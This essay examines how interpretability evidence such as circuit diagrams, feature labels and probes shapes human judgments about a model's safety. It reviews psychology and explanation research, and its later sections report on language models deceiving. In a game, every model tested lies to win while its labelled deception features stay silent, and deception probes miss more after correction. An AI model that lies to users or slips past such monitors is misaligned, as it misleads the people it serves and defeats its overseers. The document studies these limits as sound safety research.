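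Each of the six conditions had only ten students, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students held on to their beliefs most when their explanations gave a general principle, such as that firefighters must be willing to take necessary risks. Students who only restated what was in the files gave up more of their beliefs. Anderson and colleagues grant that holding on can be reasonable, since looking for an explanation may remind someone of real evidence. But the two halves of the class ended up with opposite beliefs, so at least one half was wrong.

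The caption on the head of product's diagram is also a general principle, because it attributes the failure to the completion of a familiar pattern. If she has repeated it to her board, she might well keep believing it after the diagram is withdrawn. She would be less attached to it if she had only read it. The firefighter files also produced lasting beliefs, even though they were behavioural evidence. Beliefs last when readers have explained them to themselves, so an engineer with a pet theory about the test results would be just as hard to dissuade. Internal evidence has the advantage only because it tends to come with an explanation.

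### One case against a rate

Her diagram is also a story about a single failure, and psychologists long suspected that a concrete case persuades people more than dull statistics. In 1982 Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments on this vividness effect and judged it "weak if existent at all". *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes that judgment and then reports a meta-analysis of 43 experiments with 7,575 people. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. Without outliers, the effects dropped to 0.17 and 0.22. Effects were larger in studies where people remembered more of the message.

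Several of those experiments give reason to doubt that a circuit diagram is vivid. Blondé and Girandola compared a photograph with a scientific diagram in three of their own studies, with the diagram as the less vivid version. The photograph was more persuasive in two of them and made no difference in the third. A circuit diagram is probably more vivid than a failure rate, but a transcript of the model telling a client that the rent had gone out would be more vivid still, and that transcript is behavioural evidence.

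O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compared the vividness results with those for 29 other choices a writer can make. They expressed each effect as a correlation, *r*, between the version people read and how much it persuaded them. An *r* of 0.15 is roughly a standardised difference of 0.3.

| Choice | Experiments | Average *r* | Likely range for a new experiment |
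|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics instead of a narrative example | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Text with a picture instead of text alone | 20 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| Vivid instead of plain | 37 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence instead of less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Statistics had a slight edge over narrative examples, but it was too small to distinguish from no difference. The amount of evidence mattered more than any other choice in the table, and it was one of only two among all 30 whose likely range of effects excluded zero. A reader who responds to amount would probably favour 2,000 tests over one diagram, unless the interpretability section is long enough to look like the larger body of evidence.

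Whether a story persuades more than statistics depends partly on the situation. *Narrative visualizations*, a paper on communicating risk, cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues as showing that anecdotes can persuade people more than statistics on health questions, especially when the decision is personal or the threat serious. By that logic, a story about a model that lies should sway a reader who fears a catastrophe more than one who worries about bookkeeping errors. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the influence of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances. A research column from RIETI, a Japanese economic institute, reports that people recall stories more easily than statistics, so a board that meets a month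 after the briefing may remember the diagram but not the rate.

Most of this research compares two messages that argue for the same thing. Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024), in *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, instead presented an anecdote together with statistics. Participants read that in a trial with 1,000 patients, vitamin B-12 injections had worked against chronic headaches for 87.3 per cent. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in that trial whose headaches continued. She had no side effects and was already counted in the 12.7 per cent of failures, so her story had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's view of the treatment.

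In three experiments with about 2,400 people in total, reading a story about a patient who didn't get better made people much less confident that the treatment worked. A story about a patient who got better didn't raise confidence beyond the statistics alone, and it didn't reliably cancel the negative story when people read both. In the largest experiment, some people also saw a picture of 100 figures, coloured to show how many patients benefited, with the figure for Jamie, the patient who didn't get better, circled. The picture increased their confidence, but Jamie's story lowered confidence by the same amount with or without it.

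The diagram in the head of product's folder comes from one of the 14 failures that the testers had already counted. It can be evidence about why the model fails, whereas Jamie's story was not evidence about why headaches happen, but it adds no information about how often the model fails. If she concludes from it that false reports are rarer than 0.7 per cent, she has made the participants' mistake in the opposite direction. Line and colleagues' results suggest that overestimating the rate would be the more common mistake. A diagram with a box labelled "deceive the user" would probably raise her estimate too far more easily than a harmless one would lower it.

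### A mechanism that doctors trusted

These experiments measure how students and online volunteers judge matters that have little consequence for them. In one medical case, specialists relied on a mechanistic explanation and patients died.

Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Extra beats can set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this idea in patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug. Echt, Liebson and colleagues published the results in 1991. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 per cent). This is about one additional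 death for every 21 people treated.

The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats, and extra beats were associated with sudden death. But nobody had shown that suppressing them made patients live longer. The drugs could also disturb the heart's rhythm themselves.

A developer could make the same mistake by treating features linked to deception as if they were the deception itself. It might retrain a model until those features stay inactive, confirm that they do, and report the problem solved. The model might still give false reports by another route, or might have learned to deceive in a way that no longer activates those features. Only comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change would reveal the first problem, and even that might miss the second if the model hides its deception. People remember the trial because it was a failure, so it does not show how often treatments based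 on a mechanism go wrong. It does show that confirming several steps in a causal chain is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome.

### Carrying a result to new patients

Some philosophers of medicine think that doctors have taken this lesson too far. A trial measures an average effect in its participants, who may differ from the patients a doctor treats. John Worrall's example is benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that researchers tested on patients aged 18 to 65. Once it was on sale, doctors gave it to many older people, and some of them died of liver and kidney failure. Older patients cleared the drug more slowly, so someone who knew how the body disposes of it had a reason to worry that the trial could not provide. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2014) argues that medicine should consider evidence of mechanisms alongside trials instead of ranking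 it below them.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson had set out the difficulties a year earlier. Knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, and what holds in a laboratory may not hold outside it. The reasoning is also circular, as the philosopher Daniel Steel had pointed out. To know that a mechanism works the same way in the new patients, a researcher has to study those patients, and might as well measure whether the treatment helps them.

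The circle is less of a problem for AI models. Older patients have different livers from younger ones, but the network that a bookkeeping firm uses has the same weights as the one the researchers examined. The inputs do change, and different inputs may activate other parts of the network. Even so, there is a good case for using a mechanism to predict how a model will behave in conditions that the testers didn't cover, and a reader who looked only at the 0.7 per cent would underweight internal evidence.

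The head of product's diagram implies that false reports will be about five times as common among her customers as in the tests. She can check this on 200 tasks copied from customers' real books, without settling whether every detail of the diagram is right. She should expect about seven false reports if the mechanism is correct and one or two if the old rate still holds. Four or more would be about 17 times as likely in the first case as in the second.

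## How people respond to explanations of machine-learning models

Brains, defendants and medicines are only rough stand-ins for an AI model. Since at least 2018, researchers have also shown people explanations of working machine-learning models and recorded how much they trusted the model, how often they followed it and which of its mistakes they missed. Nobody appears to have tested how features, circuit diagrams or probe results affect people who are judging whether a model is safe. The closest experiment used a language model instead of people.

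### A safety audit with a simulated judge

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the value of an explanation is how much it improves a decision. They calculate how well an ideal reasoner would decide with and without the available information, then measure how much people's decisions improve when they see the explanation. If people improve much less than the ideal reasoner, they are leaving useful evidence unused.

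One proof shows that an explanation computed from a model's input and output can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it only rearranges what she knows. It can still help ordinary people, who miss much of what the input contains. But the proof assumes that the model is fixed. A head of product doesn't know whether her model is honest or deceptive, so a finding from its activations could tell even an ideal reasoner in her position something new.

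For their safety audit, Guo and colleagues trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments and one without. The judge, a language model called Qwen3-14B, received a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, then classified that model as toxic or not. In some conditions, it also received descriptions of the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder. Qwen3-14B had generated these descriptions too.

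One or two features made no difference to the judge's accuracy, while three raised it by 2 percentage points and five by 4. An ideal reasoner would have got nearly all the available benefit from three features, and much more of it than the judge did. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge extracted too little from the features, the opposite of what the seductive allure experiments would suggest. But a judge who put too much faith in a misleading description would also fall short of the ideal, so accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm their conclusion.

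Only the judge shown features was told it was a "model security analyst", so some of the gain could have come from this difference in instructions. The instructions probably did little by themselves, since the judge shown one feature also had them and did no better. The larger doubt is whether Qwen3-14B reacts to a feature description as a person would, which the audit can't establish.

In other experiments, people have interpreted features, but only to say what the features respond to. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at the five images that most strongly activated a unit in a sparse autoencoder and named what the images had in common. They then predicted how strongly the unit would respond to each part of ten more images. One unit responded to bare branches and the other to water. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people clicked on the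 part of an image where they expected a feature to be active and described the feature in their own words. The researchers then checked whether different people's descriptions agreed.

These experiments had people test labels rather than use them to judge a model, but they do show how much work it takes to check a label. In the first experiment, people took an average of 25 minutes for two units. At that rate, the head of product would need more than half an hour to check the three boxes in her diagram. She would also need the examples behind each label, which the caption doesn't include.

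### Data scientists and their own tools

Most research on explanations concerns simpler models that predict one thing, such as a price or a diagnosis, from a list of inputs. Data scientists inspect these models with tools that plot how much each input contributes to a prediction. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use such tools on a model that predicted, from 1994 US census data, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

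The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10 per cent of the high earners with 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. Three noticed that education entered the model twice under different names, which makes each version look less important than education really is. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employees under three separate labels. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, which they could have seen without a plot.

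Kaur and colleagues found that few data scientists could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a printed tutorial. They also surveyed 197 data scientists, who leaned towards deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious about it. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the explanations into nonsense, although more experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy. This is one of the few experiments in which practitioners considered deployment after seeing misleading technical evidence, and it supports the worry about the head of product more directly than any experiment with brain scans.

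But everyone in the group of 11 had a tool, so that part of the study can't show whether the tools made things worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Participants with interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

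A head of product might change her estimate of a model's safety by the right amount after reading a diagram of how it works, then stop looking for evidence because the matter feels settled. That would be a different mistake from overweighting the diagram, though it could lead to the same decision.

### Seeing exactly how a model works

Some of the trouble in these studies came from plots that people couldn't read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this by using a model simple enough to show in full. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two of an apartment's characteristics (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw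 only the prediction. Every version of the model gave the same prediction for each apartment, so only the presentation differed.

Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-characteristic model guessed its predictions best, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did. Following it would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

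In one study, the last two apartments people saw had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected these mistakes less than people who couldn't. The researchers had chosen not to predict the direction of this result. Someone who understands a model may be better able to catch its errors, but may also be more willing to follow it.

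The later experiments suggest that attention is the cause. In one, each person estimated the price before and after seeing the model's prediction, so the researchers could calculate how far people moved towards the model's figure. This measure, which resembles the before-and-after measure of overweighting, showed no meaningful difference between the simplest transparent model and the most complex opaque one. People who saw the weights were also better at correcting the model's predictions for the odd apartments than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves. In the last experiment, the harm from seeing the weights almost disappeared among people who read a note saying that the apartment was unusual.

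So a correct and complete account of a model can lead to worse judgments without making anybody trust the model more. Participants gave the weights attention that they would otherwise have given to the apartment. The head of product could make a worse judgment for the same reason if she spent her hour on the diagram and never compared the simulated tasks with her customers' real ones. The comparison is limited because the participants were members of the public pricing single apartments, and none of them had to decide whether anyone should use the model.

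### Explanations that contain no useful information

An explanation can also improve people's decisions for reasons unrelated to what it reveals about the model. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some participants saw highlights on the ten words that had mattered most to a model's prediction, and others saw highlights on ten random words. The real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the random ones by 7, and the intervals overlap heavily.

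The random words contained no information about the model, so people can't have learned from them how it worked. Accuracy may have improved because people are poor at spotting fake reviews, so anything that made them rely on the model would have helped. In a second experiment, people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, a task they could already do, and explanations changed their accuracy by at most 2 points in either direction.

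Reviews disagree about whether explanations help. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant improvement in decisions when explanations were added. A later paper on explanation plots cites another meta-analysis, which found that people performed better with explanations, depending on the task, the type of explanation and the reader's expertise. If explanations often work by making people follow the model, this disagreement is unsurprising, since the result would depend on how good the model was.

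In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested what happens when the model is bad. Trust junk is material that raises trust in a model without helping anyone assess it. Their model predicted that law graduates would fail the bar exam if they were Black men and pass otherwise. This rule was right for 93.7 per cent of candidates. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8 per cent, so most of the Black men in the data must have passed.

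The 83 participants each predicted whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this, plus profiles of three similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. Everything on the screen was true, but the charts suggested that the model used grades and class rank, which it ignored.

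| What participants saw | Trust score | Rated fairness towards race (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and prediction | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| The same with accuracy statistics | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| The same with charts and similar candidates | 25.3 | 4.8 |

People who saw everything agreed with the model 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the other two groups. They also wrongly followed it at a higher rate, 89 per cent against 75. In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

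As in the seductive allure experiments, the added material deserved no weight. Here, though, it changed people's choices as well as their opinions of the explanation. The sample was small, and the differences in ratings of gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics could have been due to chance.

However, none of the added material came from inside the model. The 93.7 per cent was behavioural evidence, and it sounded reassuring only because participants had nothing to compare it with. Anyone who saw the one rule inside this particular model would have known immediately what was wrong. A developer could mislead the head of product in the same way with her first page, by reporting 99.3 per cent success and leaving out the previous model's 99.6.

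### Trust without a check on correctness

Correll and colleagues could call the extra trust a mistake because they had built the model to be unfair. Many studies measure trust without establishing whether the model deserves it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a written explanation helps people read the plots that data scientists use. They showed 128 people seven plots, including a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect and a chart of the factors behind one patient's predicted risk of death. Each person saw every plot twice, once alone and once with an explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

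With the text, people agreed more strongly that they understood how the model worked (3.96 versus 3.61 on a five-point scale) and trusted its prediction more (4.01 versus 3.76). The increases were slightly larger in an earlier run with 63 people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o. People who seldom used explanation tools had the largest increases on both measures. Trust also rose more among frequent AI users and people with more education.

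Almost all of the rise in trust went with the rise in felt understanding. The text had no detectable effect on trust among people who felt they understood no better. Truss and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the text helped people understand the plot or that it gave them an illusion of understanding. The study can't distinguish between the two because it didn't test comprehension or compare people's trust with whether the model was right.

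The texts also contained information that the plots lacked. The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol asked for any relevant accuracy improvements, and the text beside the circuit board reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. Readers who trusted the model more after learning this were responding to behavioural evidence. The circuit board was also one of the two cases where the text made the most difference. Part of the effect may therefore be a reasonable response to reported performance, but the study cannot show how much.

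In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings trusted an AI with explanations more than their own manual scoring. Their average trust was 7.3 for an AI without explanations, 8.4 for their own scoring and 8.8 for an AI with explanations. One participant praised the explanations but performed poorly, which the researchers took as a strong sign of misplaced trust.

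Higher trust is useful only if it depends on whether the model is trustworthy. Suppose that without a diagram the head of product would release 60 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. Her approval would be half as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. A board that began with a 10 per cent chance that a model was unsafe could lower its estimate to 5.3 per cent when she approved it. If diagrams made her 20 percentage points more likely to approve a model whether or not it was safe, she would release 80 per cent of safe models and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. The ratio would rise to 0.63, and the board could lower its estimate only to 6.5 per cent. Her approval would be weaker evidence of safety, even if she liked every diagram. Some researchers now measure this problem directly as false trust, which means accepting a model's output as correct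 when it is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses this measure to compare explanation formats.

Explanations written in sentences seem particularly persuasive. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people reading explanations of why a system had flagged a review as fake found sentences clearer and more convincing than highlighted words. Highlighting could even reduce trust, because readers did not see why those words mattered. A circuit diagram, with its labels and arrows, is closer to sentences than to highlighting.

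Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 responses from 589 people and found that deceptive explanations written by an AI were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. The study concerned claims about the world, not about models, but it matters for circuit diagrams because language models now write many of the labels, as Qwen3-14B did in the toxicity audit. Fluency is not evidence that a label is accurate.

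### What explanations do inside organisations

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports interviews with people who build and use models in industry. Interviewees described interpretability as a way to build trust between teams, and one said that "people respond to use cases and anecdotes way better than they respond to math". That is an impression from work, and research on persuasive messages gives it little support, since statistics persuaded people about as well as stories did.

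Another practitioner said that when teams far from a model's development, such as public relations, came to trust the model through interpretability, they accepted its limitations more easily. Similarly, a board that saw the circuit diagram might still believe that the model will send false payment reports in 0.7 per cent of tasks, but be less concerned about it. An experiment that measured only beliefs would then find no effect of the diagram, even if the diagram had determined the board's decision.

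### Doctors and a model with named parts

The concept bottleneck model is the model in these experiments most like a circuit diagram. It is a neural network that first scores a list of concepts with ordinary names and then makes its prediction from those scores. A user can read the scores and change one to see whether the prediction changes, which is similar to steering but simpler. The main difference is that the builders of a concept bottleneck model choose the concepts in advance and train the network to use them, whereas researchers studying a language model have to find its features and name them afterwards.

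Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested concept-based models with people in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one experiment, 12 doctors with experience of skin disease each diagnosed ten photographs, some of melanoma and some of a harmless growth. They saw the model's diagnosis and its scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and could adjust the scores with sliders. The doctors agreed with the model 80.8 per cent of the time, but it was right on only 70 per cent of the photographs.

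Part of the apparent overtrust in the 11-point gap comes from how Furby and colleagues counted agreement. They counted a doctor as agreeing if her diagnosis matched any that the model gave, including those it gave after she had moved the sliders. Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time. Agreement above the model's accuracy of 70 per cent also doesn't measure overtrust by itself, because it matters which diagnoses the doctors accepted. The doctors were right 78.3 per cent of the time, more often than the model. If the doctors and the model were choosing between the same two answers, these three figures imply that the doctors accepted about 90 per cent of the model's correct diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones.

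The doctors accepted half of the wrong answers, but they all saw the concept scores, so we can't tell how many they would have accepted without the scores. Some of the photographs may have been hard for doctors and model alike. The evidence on the sliders has a similar weakness. Doctors agreed with the first diagnosis on 66 per cent of the photographs where they moved a slider and 82 per cent of the rest. Furby and colleagues think the sliders helped doctors to trust the model by about the right amount, but the doctors chose when to use them, and probably did so when they already doubted the model.

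The second experiment did include people who were given no explanations. Its 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two models. In testing, the better model gave the textbook move 99 per cent of the time and the worse one 81 per cent.

| Advice from | Explanation | Moves that agreed with the model | Moves that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
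| Better model | None | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Better model | Concept scores | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Worse model | None | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Worse model | Concept scores | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Concept scores raised people's agreement with the worse model by about three-quarters as much as with the better one, so their extra trust depended only weakly on the model's quality. People also played better with the scores in both cases, so at least some of the extra agreement was justified. The evidence for both effects is thin because they are significant on one-sided tests but would not be on the usual two-sided tests.

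At the end, players rated how well the model's explanations had helped them understand it. People who used the better model with no explanations gave a rating of 0.74 out of 1, as high as some groups that had seen the concepts. Since they had seen no explanations, the scale must partly have measured how much they liked the model. Studies that rely on such ratings alone may therefore mistake approval of a model for approval of its explanations.

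In the skin experiment, the doctors' slider changes generally made the concept scores more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly got no better. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The doctors knew what the concepts meant, but the network combined them differently from the way a doctor would. Likewise, the head of product could be right about what "list almost complete" means and still be wrong about how much that box in the circuit diagram contributes to a false report.

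## How often pictures of a model's internals mislead

Trusting a circuit diagram is a mistake only if the diagram is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers can test this by applying an interpretability method to cases where they already know what it should find, such as a network with scrambled weights, artificial activations built from known parts, or a model that is plainly lying. User studies can't settle the question because they measure how readers respond to the evidence.

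### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In an early test of this kind, in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map barely changed. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that looks the same before and after can't show how the trained network recognised one. It mostly shows features of the photograph, such as its outlines.

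Feature visualisations have a different weakness. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations show unrelated patterns while it handles ordinary images as before. This shows what a dishonest developer could do, but it is little evidence of how often honest visualisations mislead. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite both results in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) as evidence that a method can produce compelling structure that is only weakly linked to the model's computation.

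Neuroscience had a similar embarrassment in 2009, when Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond.

The activity appeared because the analysis divides the brain into small blocks and tests each one separately. If the test wrongly marks one in 1,000 inactive blocks as active, a scan of 50,000 blocks will show about 50 active ones even in a dead fish. The remedy is to require stronger evidence for each block as the number of blocks grows. When the researchers did this, the activity disappeared.

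*Go Figure* (2025), a paper on brain images that includes a repeat of the experiment with a new salmon, points out that the famous picture shows the result before the correction. The corrected result, "no clusters", appeared only in the text, so people who know the study only from its picture have seen only the erroneous result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It reports an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, many of its internal measurements still correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A correction for the number of tests would remove these correlations, as it did for the fish.

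A probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights also did better than guessing at telling good film reviews from bad ones. This is probably because "dreadful" and "delightful" enter the network as different numbers, and random weights scramble the difference without erasing it. The probe can therefore succeed even though the network has learned nothing about films.

For such cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a scrambled network and comparing the results. Twenty scrambled versions are enough for a rough test, since a meaningless finding would beat all twenty only one time in 21.

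### One diagram out of many

A research team that draws many diagrams and shows only one can mislead readers in much the same way as the salmon scan. Anthropic said in 2025 that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and that its published examples were successes. Few developers have given a comparable figure.

At that rate, the head of product's researchers could expect readable graphs for three or four of the 14 false payment reports, leaving the other ten or so unexplained. If lies are harder to diagram than slips, the readable graphs would show slips even if most of the failures were lies.

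Selection also weakens the evidence from the diagram she does see. Suppose again that the box "list almost complete" appears in 60 per cent of diagrams of slips and 20 per cent of diagrams of lies. If the team picked a failure in advance and its diagram contains the box, the likelihood ratio for lying is one third. If the team instead drew several diagrams and showed her one that had the box, she has learned only that at least one of them had it. In the table, the failures are either all slips or all lies, and she starts with a 10 per cent probability that they are lies.

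| What the team did | Likelihood ratio for lying | Chance of lying afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drew one diagram, which had the box | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| Drew four and showed one with the box | 0.61 | 6.3% |
| Drew 14 and showed one with the box | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Drew four and reported that three had the box | 0.07 | 0.8% |

She would see the same picture in the first three cases. The last row shows that drawing more diagrams helps if she hears how all of them turned out.

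### Readable features from random networks

The boxes in a diagram depend on the labels that researchers give to features, and the usual evidence for a label is that it accurately predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable that evidence is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled per autoencoder, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a label. It then used the label to judge whether the highlighted words in other passages had activated the feature.

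In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained ones. In the small models, features from the trained versions scored clearly higher, as earlier work on a one-layer model had also found. As a check, the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

The random copies could earn good scores because language itself has structure. A random network passes on the identity of each word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" whose label predicts perfectly when it will be active. Features from the random copies tended to respond to only one word or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from a trained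 model than from a random one, but that a high average score doesn't prove it.

A readable label such as "payment requested" on the head of product's diagram is poor evidence that the model learned anything, because a feature that responds to the word "payment" would get the same label. "List almost complete" is harder to explain that way, since no single word marks the end of a list.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 but kept some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how readable their features were, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

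The word "random" overstates how restricted some of these autoencoders were. In one version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means identical. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any other direction that training favours, so it can learn a good deal. The result therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on the features.

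Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is more worrying for safety work because the true features were known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far rarer than others, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as respectable. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth found 43 per cent.

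Almost all the features they found were common. Deception in a well-trained model should be rare, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary text could miss the features that matter most to a safety team and still pass its quality checks. It is unknown how closely real activations resemble the artificial ones.

### Whether a label fits what the feature does

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on a larger scale. The researchers took published labels for Gemma's features, 500 for each of four layers, and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. The first test measured how well a method could recognise the passages with the concept. The score is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The second test was steering, which meant trying to make Gemma work the concept into its answers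 to ordinary requests. A language model marked the answers from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, use of the concept, relevance and fluency, and a low mark on any of them pulled the total down sharply.

| Method | Recognising the concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in plain words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
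| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words, with no access to the model's internals | 0.914 | not tested |

Using examples to choose the feature, instead of trusting its published label, raised recognition from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the error therefore came from the labels, which a language model had written. Counting words did nearly as well as the best internal method, so a method can score highly on passages like these without any insight into the model. The two tests are also only loosely connected, since the probe was among the best at recognising concepts and among the worst at producing them.

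Prompting's lead over other ways of steering models matters less for safety evidence than it might seem, because an instruction changes a model's behavior without showing which part of the model produces the change. The useful test of a circuit diagram is to change a labelled part and check whether this has the effect its label implies.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report more encouraging results on that question in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled Gemma's features by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. With these labels, steering came close to the result Wu and colleagues had reported for a light form of retraining, though it still trailed prompting. So some labels do name what a feature causes, at least among a few dozen strictly selected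 ones. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage", useful for checking labels but less so in a product.

Baseball is an easy concept to label, since people who discuss it use the word. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder concept, deception, by having each language model play the secret leader of one side in a game where the other players demand to know its allegiance. Lying gave the model a chance to win, since it would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a couple of games. In Gemma, features labeled, for example, "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. Only one, about secrecy, was reliably active.

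They also turned such features up and down in Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, but it still claimed "I am a Snail" when it was the Slugmaster. Turning down the banana feature did keep the model from mentioning bananas.

A simple explanation is that a feature labelled "deception" responds to text about deception, such as novels and news reports about liars. "I am a Snail" is not about deception. The reverse happened in the 491 case, where features linked to deception became active although Anthropic concluded that the model had no intention to deceive. Whether a deception feature is active is therefore weak evidence of whether the model is lying.

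DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of its features separated the responses that made the trade from the refusals. But the features that differed most had labels such as "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". A model that writes out a trade order will activate these whatever its motives, so the pattern may show only that it made the trade, which is already clear from the output. Ranking 65,000 features by how much they differ between two small groups will also produce some large differences by chance, so the top features need to be tested on new prompts.

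### The best results, and what they needed

Probes trained to detect deception have done much better than labelled features. Seth and Sankarapu cite a set of probes with ranking scores from 0.96 to 0.999 on realistic scenarios in which a model conceals something. The same probes had a reported catch rate of 95 per cent or more, but it fell to 73 per cent on one set of answers after Cooney and colleagues corrected the alarm threshold.

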